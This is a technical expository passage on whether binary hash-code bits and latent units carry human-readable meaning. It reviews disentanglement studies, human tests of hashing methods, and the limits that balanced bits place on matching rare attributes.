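Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) tested this with variational autoencoders in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*. The latent variables in these networks, which are the values in the narrow middle layer, are drawn at random, and training pulls their distribution towards a fixed one. This is usually a round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same after a rotation, so if two latent variables have equal variance, training may mix the factors they carry at any angle. On a grid, a point's nearest neighbours lie along the axes and its diagonal neighbours are at least $\sqrt2$ times as far away, so training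 a network to keep similar images close together encourages it to line factors up with axes.

They trained 300 networks of each type on each of six image collections with known factors. The discrete networks had the better median in 31 of 36 combinations of collection and score. The main score was the mutual information gap, which reaches 100 only if one latent variable determines a factor and no other carries information about it. Discrete variables improved its median by 50 to 336 percent on five collections, but not on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys.

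These are large relative gains on low scores. The discrete networks' medians ranged from 8.5 to 28.8. A further penalty on dependence between the variables raised the best median to 42.4, so even then most factors were far from having a dedicated variable.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, separated the factors better by limiting each latent variable to ten learned values. Their modularity score is 1 if every latent variable carries information about a single factor. Averaged over four datasets, it rose from 0.40 for a plain autoencoder to 0.76. Part of the gain came from strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, since the score fell to 0.63 without it. Later work kept this restriction and added to it. *Tripod* (2024) fixes the allowed values in advance and adds two further constraints. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized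 Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports that representing latent variables with single numbers balanced reconstruction and separation better than using vectors.

Hsu and colleagues worried that they had fitted their method to the benchmarks, where the factors are themselves discrete and the images have almost no noise. They also wrote that they don't fully understand why the method works so well. Some assumption is unavoidable, because recovering factors from unlabelled data is impossible in general without one.

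This evidence is encouraging but indirect for hash codes. A variable with ten values can represent all the object colours in a drawn scene, while a bit can only divide them into two groups, and nothing ensures that people would choose the same groups. The collections also have only a handful of factors, far fewer than web photographs. The result probably matters most for codes that a network learns together with its features, as in semantic hashing, and least for ITQ and random hyperplanes.

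### Rotating the units of a trained network

Ordinary image networks offer more direct evidence that training can make some axes special. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives two possible explanations for why single units sometimes match human concepts. Concepts may lie along most directions, so that any axis would match one, or matches may be unusual and occur because training aligns concepts with the units.

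To decide between them, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognise places. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they compared the marked regions with the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 percent. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4 percent of the total area the two covered. They then counted the distinct concepts that had a detector.

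A random rotation of the 256 units lowered the count by 80 percent. The count fell steadily as the rotation grew. The rotated layer contained the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also reports a significant drop in two other AlexNets, one of which had learned to recognise objects.

So the argument from free rotation does not apply to these units, even though no one trained them to be readable. This is probably because AlexNet sets negative values to zero separately for each unit. Rotating the values before this step would change what the network computes, whereas rotating the scores in ITQ leaves its variance goal and all distances unchanged.

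The match with concepts was loose, however, because it required only a 4 percent overlap. The 0.5 percent cutoff also selects only the strongest responses, while a typical hash bit is on for half of the collection. Bau and colleagues asked people to check the names. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted the automatic name for 71 percent of the units they found interpretable, compared with 91 percent for names other people had written. But the raters saw only the 15 images with the strongest responses, which can make almost any direction look meaningful.

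Hashing methods usually lose this partial advantage. Each bit is a thresholded weighted sum of many units, which mixes them much as the random rotation did. So a network with a unit for "bus" can produce a code in which no bit means "bus".

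## Human tests of bits from classic hashing methods

If training for distances leaves most bits without a readable meaning, people should mostly fail to find one when they look at the bits. Liu, Wiliem and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Automatic and Quantitative evaluation of attribute discovery methods*, asking "Do these binary codes really have meaning?" For individual bits, they showed people photographs where the bit was 0 and photographs where it was 1, and they built an automatic score to replace the human judgments. They extended the work in *What is the Best Way for Extracting Meaningful Attributes from Pictures?* (2016), adding one method and one dataset.

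### The methods

The first paper compares three methods that don't use labels with two that learn from class labels, PiCoDes and Discriminative Binary Codes. The three without labels are random hyperplanes, ITQ (which rotates the principal components before thresholding) and Spectral Hashing (which is designed to produce balanced, uncorrelated bits).

In *PICODES*, Bergamo, Torresani and Fitzgibbon wanted short codes that would let a simple classifier recognise categories that were not in the training data. They trained on 79,770 photographs from 2,659 classes, alternating between two steps. First, they kept the bits fixed and fitted a weighted sum of them for each class to separate it from the rest. Then they kept those sums fixed and refitted the bits one at a time. They fitted each bit to put photographs on the side of its boundary that lowered the classification error, giving more weight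 to photographs whose side affected the error more. A bit therefore tends to keep a class together, but it can put any mixture of classes on either side. They chose these "abstract categories" over a predefined list of attributes because they gave better accuracy for the same code length. They illustrated six of 128 bits with the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring photographs, a display that can make almost any direction look meaningful, and did not test the bits on people.

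Rastegari, Farhadi and Forsyth (2012) introduced Discriminative Binary Codes in *Attribute discovery via predictable discriminative binary codes*. This method also starts from class labels but doesn't always follow them. Each training photograph gets its own code, and the codes separate the categories as far as possible unless there is strong visual evidence against it. A photograph that looks like a member of another class can therefore have a code closer to that class. The codes must also be predictable from the image. Photographs with similar features should get the same value for a bit, so the boundary for each bit avoids cutting through tight groups of photographs. The researchers concluded that the codes can reveal attributes that help to tell categories apart.

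The longer paper adds Kernel-Based Supervised Hashing, which uses labels to bring the codes of similar photographs together and push those of dissimilar ones apart.

### What people saw in the bits

Liu and colleagues ran the human test on two collections. One has cropped photographs of objects with 64 attribute labels each, such as "metal" and "occluded", and the other has photographs of 717 kinds of scene with 102 labels each. Every method produced 32-bit codes.

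The participants were university staff and students from fields that included engineering, history and philosophy. Each response covered eight bits chosen at random. For each bit, the participant saw photographs with the bit on and others with it off, and judged whether the two sets represented a consistent visual concept. Liu and colleagues collected over 100 responses and counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0; the table gives the averages. The figures for Kernel-Based Supervised Hashing come from the longer paper, and the other figures are the same in both papers.

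| Method | Uses class labels | Objects | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hyperplanes | No | 0% | 0% |
| ITQ | No | 20% | 22% |
| Spectral Hashing | No | 34% | 25% |
| Discriminative Binary Codes | Yes | 32% | 30% |
| Kernel-Based Supervised Hashing | Yes | 60% | 25% |
| PiCoDes | Yes | 71% | 43% |

The zeros for random hyperplanes are perhaps the most useful figures here. Neither of Liu and colleagues' papers gives a rule for choosing the photographs, but if the display had made everything look meaningful, people would have answered yes for some random hyperplanes too. So the 20 to 34 percent for ITQ and Spectral Hashing probably reflects more than people's readiness to see patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did find patterns in most random directions, but they saw only top-scoring sentences, whereas Liu and colleagues showed both sides of each bit.

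The study has no upper baseline, because nobody rated real attributes in the same way. Some real attributes, such as "occluded", may be hard to recognise from two sets of photographs. If people had said yes to only 80 percent of the real attributes, 71 percent for PiCoDes would be close to the best possible result.

The percentages are also imprecise. A hundred responses of eight bits each make 800 judgments. If these were spread evenly over five methods and two collections, each percentage would be based on 80 judgments, but the papers don't report the split. With 80 independent judgments, a result of 30 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The real margin is wider because one person's eight answers are not independent, and neither are several people's answers about the same bit. PiCoDes clearly beat ITQ and Spectral Hashing on objects, but the differences among ITQ,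 Spectral Hashing and Discriminative Binary Codes on scenes could easily be due to chance.

The papers report only averages, so 34 percent does not necessarily mean that a third of the bits are readable. About 11 of the 32 bits might have looked meaningful to everyone, or every bit might have looked meaningful to a third of the participants. Results for each bit would distinguish these cases.

The participants also didn't have to name anything, so two people could both say yes to a bit while one saw "outdoors" and the other saw "blue". Parikh and Grauman avoided this problem by asking for a word. A yes doesn't show that people could use a name to sort new photographs, either. The figures are therefore more likely to overstate the share of readable bits than to understate it.

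### What class labels added

All three methods that use class labels did at least about as well as ITQ and Spectral Hashing, but their gains varied a lot. On objects, PiCoDes and Kernel-Based Supervised Hashing roughly doubled Spectral Hashing's result. On scenes, only PiCoDes did clearly better than the others. The results for Discriminative Binary Codes were always close to those for Spectral Hashing.

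Part of the difference between the collections may come from the choice of test photographs. In the object collection, 6,355 of the 8,999 test photographs show one of the 20 training categories. In the scene collection, Liu and colleagues trained on 144 of the 717 categories and drew test photographs from all 717, so only about a fifth came from a training category. A bit that groups a few training categories will look consistent as long as the photographs come from those categories. That would explain why PiCoDes fell from 71 to 43 percent and Kernel-Based Supervised Hashing from 60 to 25 while ITQ hardly changed, but not why Discriminative Binary Codes also hardly changed.

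Liu and colleagues suggest that PiCoDes beats Discriminative Binary Codes because it learns each attribute individually, while Discriminative Binary Codes learns the whole description of a category at once. This explanation is only partly convincing, because although PiCoDes refits its bits one at a time, it scores each bit by what it adds to all the others, so a bit can be useful without meaning anything on its own.

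### A score to replace the people

Human judgments are slow to collect. Liu and colleagues estimated that one worker, at two minutes per bit, would need 320 minutes to check 32 bits from each of five methods. Their automatic score took 105 seconds for all the collections. It relies on the assumption, from Parikh and Grauman's work, that meaningful attributes resemble each other.

The score treats each bit and each human-labelled attribute as a list of yes/no answers, one for each of the N test images. Liu and colleagues then use two measures of how far a code's K bits are from the labelled attributes.

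The one-to-one distance pairs each bit with a different attribute. A program finds the bit and the attribute that agree on the most images, sets that pair aside, and repeats until it runs out of bits or attributes. With answers written as 0 and 1, the distance is the average number of images on which the members of a pair disagree,

$$\delta_{\text{one}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\#\{i : z_k(i)\neq h_{m(k)}(i)\},$$

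where $z_k$ is the list for bit $k$ and $h_{m(k)}$ is the list for the attribute paired with it.

The convex distance lets a bit resemble a mixture of attributes. For each bit, it finds the weights that bring the mixture closest,

$$\min_{r}\Big\lVert \sum_j r_j h_j - z_k\Big\rVert^2,\qquad r_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j r_j=1,$$

and averages the remaining error over the bits. In the object collection, for example, "leaf" and "pot" together come close to "vegetation". With half the weight on each, the mixture is 1 for a photograph with both, 0.5 for a photograph with one and 0 for a photograph with neither.

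These distances are hard to interpret on their own, so Liu and colleagues calibrated them with mixtures of real and random attributes. They divided the labelled attributes into a reference set and a held-back set. The held-back attributes should be close to the reference set because people chose both. They then added random splits of the images to the held-back set, which moved it further away, until it was as far from the reference set as the learned bits were. If this took $g$ random splits and the held-back set had $s$ attributes, the score is

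$$\gamma = 100\cdot\frac{s}{s+g}.$$

For example, with 32 held-back attributes and 96 random splits, the score is 25. The final score is the average of the results for the two distances.

Liu and colleagues relate the score to the percentage of meaningful attributes in a set, but it can't be used as the percentage of meaningful bits in a code, because both distances are averages over the whole code. A code with 8 bits that match attributes exactly and 24 random bits can get the same score as one in which all 32 bits slightly resemble attributes and none is readable.

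As a check, they confirmed that held-back attributes were closest to the reference set on every collection and that random splits were furthest away. Adding random splits to a learned code also increased its distance from the reference set, as expected.

### Rare attributes and half-on bits

The one-to-one distance measures raw agreement, which depends heavily on how often a bit is on. Dividing the distances in the longer paper by the number of test photographs gives the average disagreement for 32-bit codes. The scores in the table also come from that paper.

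| Set compared with the reference attributes | Objects: disagreement | Objects: score | Scenes: disagreement | Scenes: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back real attributes | 14% | – | 14% | – |
| PiCoDes | 21% | 63.3 | 23% | 71.5 |
| Kernel-Based Supervised Hashing | 27% | 38.9 | 37% | 23.0 |
| Spectral Hashing | 39% | 11.7 | 37% | 23.8 |
| Discriminative Binary Codes | 41% | 8.4 | 36% | 24.6 |
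| ITQ | 44% | 4.5 | 40% | 16.4 |
| Random hyperplanes | 47% | 1.7 | 46% | 3.4 |
| Random splits | 49% | – | 47% | – |

The 16-bit results on objects show the problem most clearly. The held-back attributes disagreed with their partners on only 3.6 percent of photographs, although the partners were different attributes. This is probably because most attributes in this collection are rare, so two of them agree on most photographs because both are absent. The random splits were on for about half of the photographs and disagreed with everything about half of the time.

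Base rates distort this distance too. For a rare attribute, a bit that is always off gets a smaller distance than one that is on for half of the photographs, including every one with the attribute. The distance therefore penalizes methods with balanced bits, whatever those bits mean.

PiCoDes does not require its bits to be balanced. With 16 bits, its average disagreement on objects was 4.0 percent. This is possible only if its bits were on about as often as the attributes they matched, and that similarity in frequency alone may explain some of its high score. Random splits with the same prevalence as the real attributes, made for example by shuffling the real labels among the photographs, would have been a fairer baseline.

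The longer paper had a calibration problem that may have the same cause. When Liu and colleagues divided the object attributes at random, PiCoDes bits had a convex distance of 12.5 from the reference set, while the held-back real attributes had a distance of 18.3. By this measure the learned bits were more meaningful than real attributes. To correct this, they always put the 22 attributes that were hardest to reconstruct from the others, including "metal", "3D boxy" and "occluded", in the reference set. The held-back attributes then had a slightly smaller distance than the PiCoDes bits, 12.1 against 12.7. They took a large reconstruction error to mean that an attribute is independent of the others, but a common attribute is also hard to reconstruct from rare ones, so the selection may have worked by removing common attributes from the held-back set.

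The new calibration used the same bits and human answers, but it lowered the score for Spectral Hashing on objects from 23.7 to 11.7 and the score for PiCoDes from 81.2 to 63.3. The scores on scenes changed by one point or less.

### How well the score predicts people's answers

In the longer paper, a logarithmic curve relating the six methods' scores to the human results has an R² (the share of variation the curve explains) of 0.99 on objects and 0.98 on scenes. Liu and colleagues also adapted the statistical model that Parikh and Grauman had used to predict nameability. The adapted model had an R² of 0.64 on objects and 0.89 on scenes, and it rated more of ITQ's bits meaningful than Spectral Hashing's, contrary to the participants' judgments. Liu and colleagues point out that the model was designed for repeated human feedback and received none here.

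The fit is less impressive than it looks, because each curve has two free parameters and only six points to fit, and the two collections need different curves. On objects, a score of 38.9 went with 60 percent yes answers, while on scenes a score of 71.5 went with 43 percent. The score can rank methods within one collection fairly well, but someone with a new collection couldn't use it to estimate how many bits people would find meaningful.

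Liu and colleagues also computed scores for two collections without a human test. One contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal, which they thought participants would need expert knowledge to judge. The other, new in the longer paper, contains videos of eight kinds of social event, such as parades and wedding receptions, which would have been awkward to display and more subjective to judge. Spectral Hashing scored highest on both, with 80.7 on animals and 48.3 on videos, compared with 70.5 and 36.8 for PiCoDes. This reversal should be tested with people before anyone relies on it, because PiCoDes was well ahead wherever people judged the bits.

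### Why Spectral Hashing may have beaten ITQ

Spectral Hashing requires balanced, uncorrelated bits, and people still found a concept in 34 percent of its bits on objects and 25 percent on scenes. The requirement therefore doesn't rule out meaningful-looking bits, but these results don't show whether it makes them more or less common. A comparison with ITQ can't isolate its effect, because ITQ also aims for balanced, uncorrelated bits. The papers also don't report how balanced either method's bits were on the test photographs. PiCoDes did better without the requirement, but it also used class labels.

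Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Spectral Hashing's focus on keeping near neighbours together, while ITQ fits the overall distribution of the data. ITQ's rotation could also explain it, because it mixes all K principal components into every bit, whereas each Spectral Hashing bit depends on only one. If some leading components correspond to something visible, such as bright versus dark or open versus cluttered, the rotation would make that harder to see in any single bit. One way to distinguish between the two explanations would be to threshold the principal components with and without a rotation and show people both sets of bits.

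The difference is also uncertain. It is 14 points on objects, about twice the standard error if each figure rests on 80 independent judgments, and 3 points on scenes.

### Hand-made features and later networks

All these bits came from hand-designed features, such as colour histograms and summaries of texture and edge directions. Liu and colleagues tripled the number of feature dimensions, then cut it by 40 percent with principal component analysis. They did this for every method because PiCoDes performs poorly without the expansion. A flat boundary in such a space can separate green photographs from grey ones more easily than winged animals from wingless ones. The features of a modern network are much closer to object categories, so the same hashing methods might now produce more bits that people recognise, although ITQ would still mix the features.

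There seems to be no later study in which people judged single bits from a deep hashing network. In their longer paper, Liu and colleagues knew of no similar work on deep learning. Several later methods aim for readable codes but offer other kinds of evidence. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2023) try to link hash codes explicitly to visual attributes, and illustrate this with images retrieved by a single bit, which they interpret themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Attribute-Aware Hash Codes for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval via Query Optimization*, also want each bit to correspond to an attribute.

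*ConceptHash* (2024) gives a meaning to small groups of bits rather than to single bits. One test used a 6-bit code made of three 2-bit groups. The researchers cropped the region of each photograph that a group attends to and found heads, bodies and wings in birds, and headlights, windows and wheels in cars. They also compared these regions with human labels for bird parts. This is good evidence of which regions the network attends to, but it doesn't show what the two bits record about a wing.

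The closest human tests concern ordinary network units with real-valued outputs. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether an automatically generated name fit the image regions that activated a unit most strongly. The acceptance rate rose from 37 percent in AlexNet's first layer to 71 percent in its fifth. *VITAL* (2025) tested artificial pictures that show what a neuron responds to, with 58 participants. In its hardest task, participants had to work out what the neuron encodes from these pictures alone, without a class label or reference photograph. That is closer to naming than a yes/no judgment is, but it covers only what excites a neuron, whereas a description of a hash bit must also exclude the items with the bit off.

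*Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations* (2016), published the same year as Liu and colleagues' study, used a test that would suit hash bits better. Workers saw a word and two photographs, one from the word's positive set and one from its negative set, and chose the one that fitted the word better, or neither. The researchers used 50 random pairs for each of 100 words, with five workers per pair, and counted a pair as a success if more than three workers chose the positive photograph. They asked for comparisons because people find absolute ratings harder. For a hash bit, the word would be a name that other people had proposed, and the pair would be one random photograph with the bit on and one with it off. The same test could be run on random hyperplanes and on real attributes, and the results for real attributes would supply the upper limit that Liu and colleagues' study lacks.

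## What balanced bits can and cannot stand for

Spectral Hashing made balanced bits a standard requirement, meaning that each bit is on for half of the collection. People still saw a concept in some of its bits, but a balanced bit can't correspond exactly to an attribute that only one item in twenty has.

### Why half-on bits help a search

The information in a bit depends on how often it is on. For a bit that is on for a share $q$ of the items, the entropy is

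$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) describes as the average surprise of a single draw. It is highest at $q=\tfrac12$, where the bit carries one full bit of information, and falls to zero for a bit that never changes. A bit that is on for 5 percent of the items carries 0.29 bits, and one that is on for 99 percent carries 0.08. Filippou and Manunjatha (2014), in *Assigning affinity-preserving binary hash codes to images*, remark that a designer could just as well drop a bit of the latter kind.

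Balanced bits also spread the items over more buckets. If a bit is on for a fraction $q$ of the items, two random items have the same value for it with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. This is 0.5 for a balanced bit and 0.905 for a bit that is on for 5 percent of the items. With 16 independent balanced bits, about one random pair of items in 65,000 shares a whole code. If each bit is instead on for 5 percent of the items, about one pair in five does, and the fullest bucket is far too large to use as a shortlist.

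Balance doesn't indicate what a bit represents. A bit set by flipping a coin for each item would also be balanced, with an entropy of 1.

### A layer that splits every batch in half

Li and van Gemert (2020), in *Deep Unsupervised Image Hashing by Maximizing Bit Entropy*, tested how much balance helps in a deep network. A plain threshold at zero can waste bits. If four images have scores of 0.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 3, all four get a 1, so the bit doesn't distinguish them. When Li and van Gemert trained 16-bit codes this way on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, some bits had the same value for every photograph.

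The "bi-half" layer replaces the threshold during training. For each bit, it ranks the scores of the 32 images in a batch and assigns 1 to the top 16 and 0 to the rest. Ranking has no useful gradient, so the training procedure skips this step when updating the network and adds a term that pulls each score towards its assigned value. The loss compares the similarity of two images' codes with the similarity of their features in a pretrained network. By the end of training, about half the scores are above zero and half below, so a plain threshold is enough for new images.

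The table compares this layer with GreedyHash, an earlier method that uses the plain threshold. The measure is mean average precision, which is high when items of the query's class rank near the top of the results. UCF-101 is a collection of videos showing 101 types of human action.

| Code length | CIFAR-10: plain threshold | CIFAR-10: bi-half | UCF-101: plain threshold | UCF-101: bi-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
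| 16 bits | 44.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 | 59.3 |
| 32 bits | 47.2 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 66.1 |
| 64 bits | 50.1 | 59.5 | 67.2 | 68.5 |

On CIFAR-10, 16-bit codes with the bi-half layer beat 64-bit codes without it. On the videos, the layer's advantage shrank from 20 points to about one as the code got longer, perhaps because wasted bits matter less in a long code. Li and van Gemert also tried thresholding at a running estimate of the median. This beat the plain threshold but not the bi-half layer, and it was unstable with small batches.

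Balance doesn't always help, though. Filippou and Manunjatha cut each feature vector into pieces and made one bit per piece by clustering its values into two groups. Forcing the two groups to be the same size did not improve retrieval on scene photographs, and they concluded that good codes don't require bits that are on half the time. This was a small experiment on one collection. It is also compatible with the later result, because ordinary clustering into two groups probably leaves few bits that hardly ever change, so balancing has little to fix.

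Many newer methods don't set the rate of each bit directly. Moummad and colleagues use a loss term that spreads out the scores as a whole, and Zaher, Moummad and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*, use a similar term to train an image network on 256-bit messages. *Collision-Resistant Single-Pass Method for Unsupervised Fine-Grained Image Hashing* (2026) trains the codes of different images to differ in half of their positions, as random codes do. This encourages balance indirectly. If a bit is 1 for a fraction $q$ of items, two random items differ on that bit with probability $2q(1-q)$, which reaches one half only when $q$ is one half.

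With 32-bit codes for photographs of 200 bird species, that method had a mean average precision of 30.2, compared with 10.9 for the bi-half layer on the same pretrained network. Spreading the codes out was not enough to produce this gain. With 12-bit codes and the spreading loss alone, 3.6 of every 10,000 pairs of photographs shared a code, close to the 2.4 expected from random codes, but the retrieval score was only 2.9. The full method, which also groups similar images and gives more weight to unusual details, scored 20.9 even though more than twice as many pairs shared a code.

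### The best match a half-on bit can reach

Suppose that 30 percent of the photographs in a collection show vehicles. A bit that is on for half the collection can be on for all the vehicle photographs, but it must also be on for another 20 percent. So two in five of the photographs with the bit on would show something else.

The phi coefficient turns this into a general limit. In terms of the attribute's prevalence $p$, the share $q$ of items with the bit on and the share $r$ with both, it is

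$$\phi=\frac{r-pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

With $p$ and $q$ fixed, phi grows with $r$. If the attribute is no more common than the bit, $r$ can be at most $p$, which happens when the bit is on for every item with the attribute. Putting $r=p$ into the formula gives

$$\phi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}},\qquad\text{and for } q=\tfrac12,\qquad \phi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A bit that is off for every item with the attribute has the same value with a minus sign, so flipping the bit doesn't make the value any larger in magnitude.

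Mutual information has a matching limit. When the best possible half-on bit is off, the attribute is certainly absent. When it is on, the attribute is present in a share $2p$ of the items. The bit therefore removes

$$I_{\max}=H(p)-\tfrac12 H(2p)$$

of the $H(p)$ bits of uncertainty about the attribute.

| Prevalence of the attribute | Highest phi | Most information the bit can give | Share of "on" items with the attribute, at best |
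|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.05 of 0.29 bits | 10% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.11 of 0.47 bits | 20% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.24 of 0.72 bits | 40% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.40 of 0.88 bits | 60% |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.61 of 0.97 bits | 80% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 of 1.00 bits | 100% |

These limits hold for every training method, however good its features are. When 5 percent of items have an attribute, even the best bit that is on for half the items leaves more than four fifths of the uncertainty about the attribute. Someone who predicted that the bit is on only for items with the attribute would be wrong about nine in ten of the items where the bit is on.

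### How common nameable attributes are

The limit matters only if the attributes people name are usually rare. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes/no labels. In *Welcome to CelebA*, Yumi counted how often each label applies. The table lists eight of the labels and, for each, the highest phi that a bit could reach if it were on for half the photographs.

| Label | Share of photographs | Highest phi |
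|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48.2% | 0.96 |
| Male | 41.7% | 0.85 |
| Wavy hair | 32.0% | 0.69 |
| Black hair | 23.9% | 0.56 |
| Bangs | 15.2% | 0.42 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 0.26 |
| Wearing a hat | 4.9% | 0.23 |
| Bald | 2.2% | 0.15 |

For labels that apply to most photographs, such as "young", the same limit is calculated from the share of photographs without the label. Seven of the 40 labels split the collection evenly enough for a balanced bit to reach a phi of about 0.8 or more. They include "smiling", "mouth slightly open", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive", though people may well disagree on the last. For 22 labels the highest possible phi is below 0.5, and for 14 of those it is below a third.

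The labels contain errors. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) reports that 43 percent of the photographs labeled "bald" should not have that label, and about 7 percent of those not labeled "mustache" should have it. If these rates hold for the whole collection, the true prevalence is about 1.7 percent for baldness and over 10 percent for mustaches. The highest phi a balanced bit could reach would then fall from 0.15 to 0.13 for baldness and rise from 0.21 to 0.34 for mustaches, both still low.

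Some datasets have far more imbalanced labels than CelebA. *Imbalanced Deep Learning by Minority Class Incremental Rectification* (2018) reports that CelebA's most imbalanced label has 43 photographs without the attribute for every one with it, while the largest ratio in a collection of clothing photographs is 4,162 to one. Bird attributes can also be rare. *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition* (2018) counts a species as having an attribute if at least half of its photographs show it. By that rule, only 130 of 307 attributes apply to five or more of the 200 species. The other 177 apply to at most four species, or 2 percent. If every species had the same number of photographs, a bit that is on for half of all photographs could reach a phi of at most 0.14 with any of these 177 species-level labels.

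Animals with Attributes 2 is much more favourable. It has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with values for 85 attributes of each kind, according to ISTA, the Austrian institute that hosts it. *VL-Taboo* (2022) reports that an animal has 31 of these attributes on average, so each attribute applies to 36 percent of the kinds on average. A balanced bit could reach a phi of up to 0.76 with an attribute of exactly that prevalence. However, many of the attributes may still be rare, and the labels describe whole species, so a photograph can be labelled with an attribute that it doesn't show.

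How common an attribute is also depends on the collection. "Has wings" may apply to half of a mixed set of animals and vehicles, almost everything in a set of birds, and almost nothing in a set of street scenes. A bit that is on for half the items could match this attribute in the first collection but not in the other two.

### Broad divisions and unions

A balanced bit can have a low phi with every listed attribute and still be readable if its name describes a broad division of the collection, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes.

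A half-on bit can also match a union of attributes. In CelebA, "black hair" and "brown hair" together cover up to 44 percent of the photographs, which would allow a phi of 0.89, and the union has a short name, "dark hair". Most unions have no short name, such as "bangs, blond hair, a necklace, eyeglasses or a hat". This one covers at most 54 percent of the photographs, so a half-on bit could match it closely. People who saw the photographs sorted by that bit would be unlikely to come up with the list, although they could apply it once they had it.

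Comparing bits with labels one at a time makes it hard to detect a bit that stands for a union of attributes. Suppose a bit is on for half the items and is exactly the union of ten attributes that never occur together, each with a prevalence of 5 percent. Its phi with each attribute is 0.23, which looks weak but is the maximum possible at these prevalences. Dividing phi by that maximum gives 1, which shows that the bit is on for every item with the attribute. But a bit that means "outdoors" could also score 1 for hats, if everyone wearing a hat was outdoors. A high ratio is therefore a reason to check what else turns the bit on, but is not enough to name the bit after the attribute.

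### Softer penalties and lower targets

Most designers do not enforce exact balance. *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026), which applies hashing to recommendations, replaces the strict requirement with a penalty because the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method for it is known. *Contrastive Multi-View Graph Hashing* (2025) uses the penalty

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}U_{ik}\Big)^2,$$

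where $U_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ for bit $k$. Since this adds up scores and not bits, four items with scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 incur no penalty, even though the bit is on for only one of them. The method has another loss term that pushes every score towards −1 or 1, which mostly closes this gap.

When the scores are −1 or 1, the penalty for a bit is proportional to $(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the fraction of items for which the bit is on. A bit that is on for 40 percent of the items incurs 4 percent of the penalty for a bit that never changes. At 30 percent it incurs 16 percent, and at 5 percent it incurs 81 percent. A soft penalty therefore allows a bit for "male" or "wavy hair" but discourages one for "wearing a hat", unless the penalty's weight is small or the rest of the loss strongly favours such a bit.

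A designer can also aim for bits that are on less than half the time. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, trained a 16-bit code for text with a soft target of six active bits per document, or 37.5 percent. They also examined a version without the balance penalty. In the main version, each bit was on for between 33.7 and 39.6 percent of 127,600 news items. A bit that is on 37.5 percent of the time still carries 0.95 bits of information, so the lower target reduces the code's capacity only slightly.

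A bit at the target rate can match a topic or other attribute moderately better than a bit that is on for half the items. The news items come from four equally common topics, and the highest possible phi between a bit and one of these topics rises from 0.58 for a half-on bit to 0.75 for a bit at the target rate. For an attribute found in 5 percent of items, the limit rises only from 0.23 to 0.30.

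Setting the target much lower creates the opposite problem. A bit that is on for 5 percent of the items can match "wearing a hat", but its highest phi with an attribute that half of the items have is again 0.23. It also carries only 0.29 bits of information, so a code would need about three and a half times as many bits to match the capacity of a balanced code. Because attributes in one collection can range from 2 to 50 percent, no single target suits all of them. Some binary autoencoders for language models drop the target and train for low entropy instead, which suits rare features but makes the code less compact.

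### Rare attributes as combinations of bits

Several balanced bits together can single out a rare attribute. Four independent bits that are each on for half the items are all on for one item in 16, or 6.25 percent, which is close to the share of CelebA photographs with eyeglasses. Iacus and Qi select documents this way, requiring certain bits to be on and ignoring the rest. Their target rate for each bit is below one half, and at that rate three independent bits would select about 5 percent of the documents.

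A conjunction is easiest to read when each of its bits has a name. If four bits meant "outdoors", "contains an animal", "mostly blue" and "seen from below", people could guess that photographs with all four would often show birds in flight. But a conjunction could also be readable when none of its bits is, for example if four bits without names were all on only in photographs of people with eyeglasses. In both cases, if the conjunction matched its attribute exactly, each bit would have a phi of only 0.26 with that attribute, so a search for the best single bit would probably miss the conjunction.

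Searching through conjunctions instead of single bits makes chance matches more likely. A 16-bit code has 1,820 sets of four bits, and 29,120 conjunctions if each bit may be required to be either on or off. Checking a match on separate items is therefore even more important. The figure of one in 16 also depends on the four bits being independent. If they tend to be on together, their conjunction covers more of the collection, and if two of them are never on together, it covers nothing.

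## What independent bits can and cannot stand for

Spectral Hashing also requires its bits to be uncorrelated. Weiss and colleagues wanted independent bits but settled for uncorrelated ones because that made the problem easier to write down and solve. The attributes people name tend not to meet either requirement, because they often occur together. For example, most things with a beak also have feathers.

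### Uncorrelated bits can still determine each other

Two uncorrelated bits are also independent, because zero correlation, together with how often each bit is on, determines how often all four combinations occur. Three bits can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, if two bits are fair coin tosses and the third is their XOR, which is 1 when the tosses differ, then each pair is uncorrelated, but any two bits determine the third.

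| First bit | Second bit | Third bit (XOR) | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

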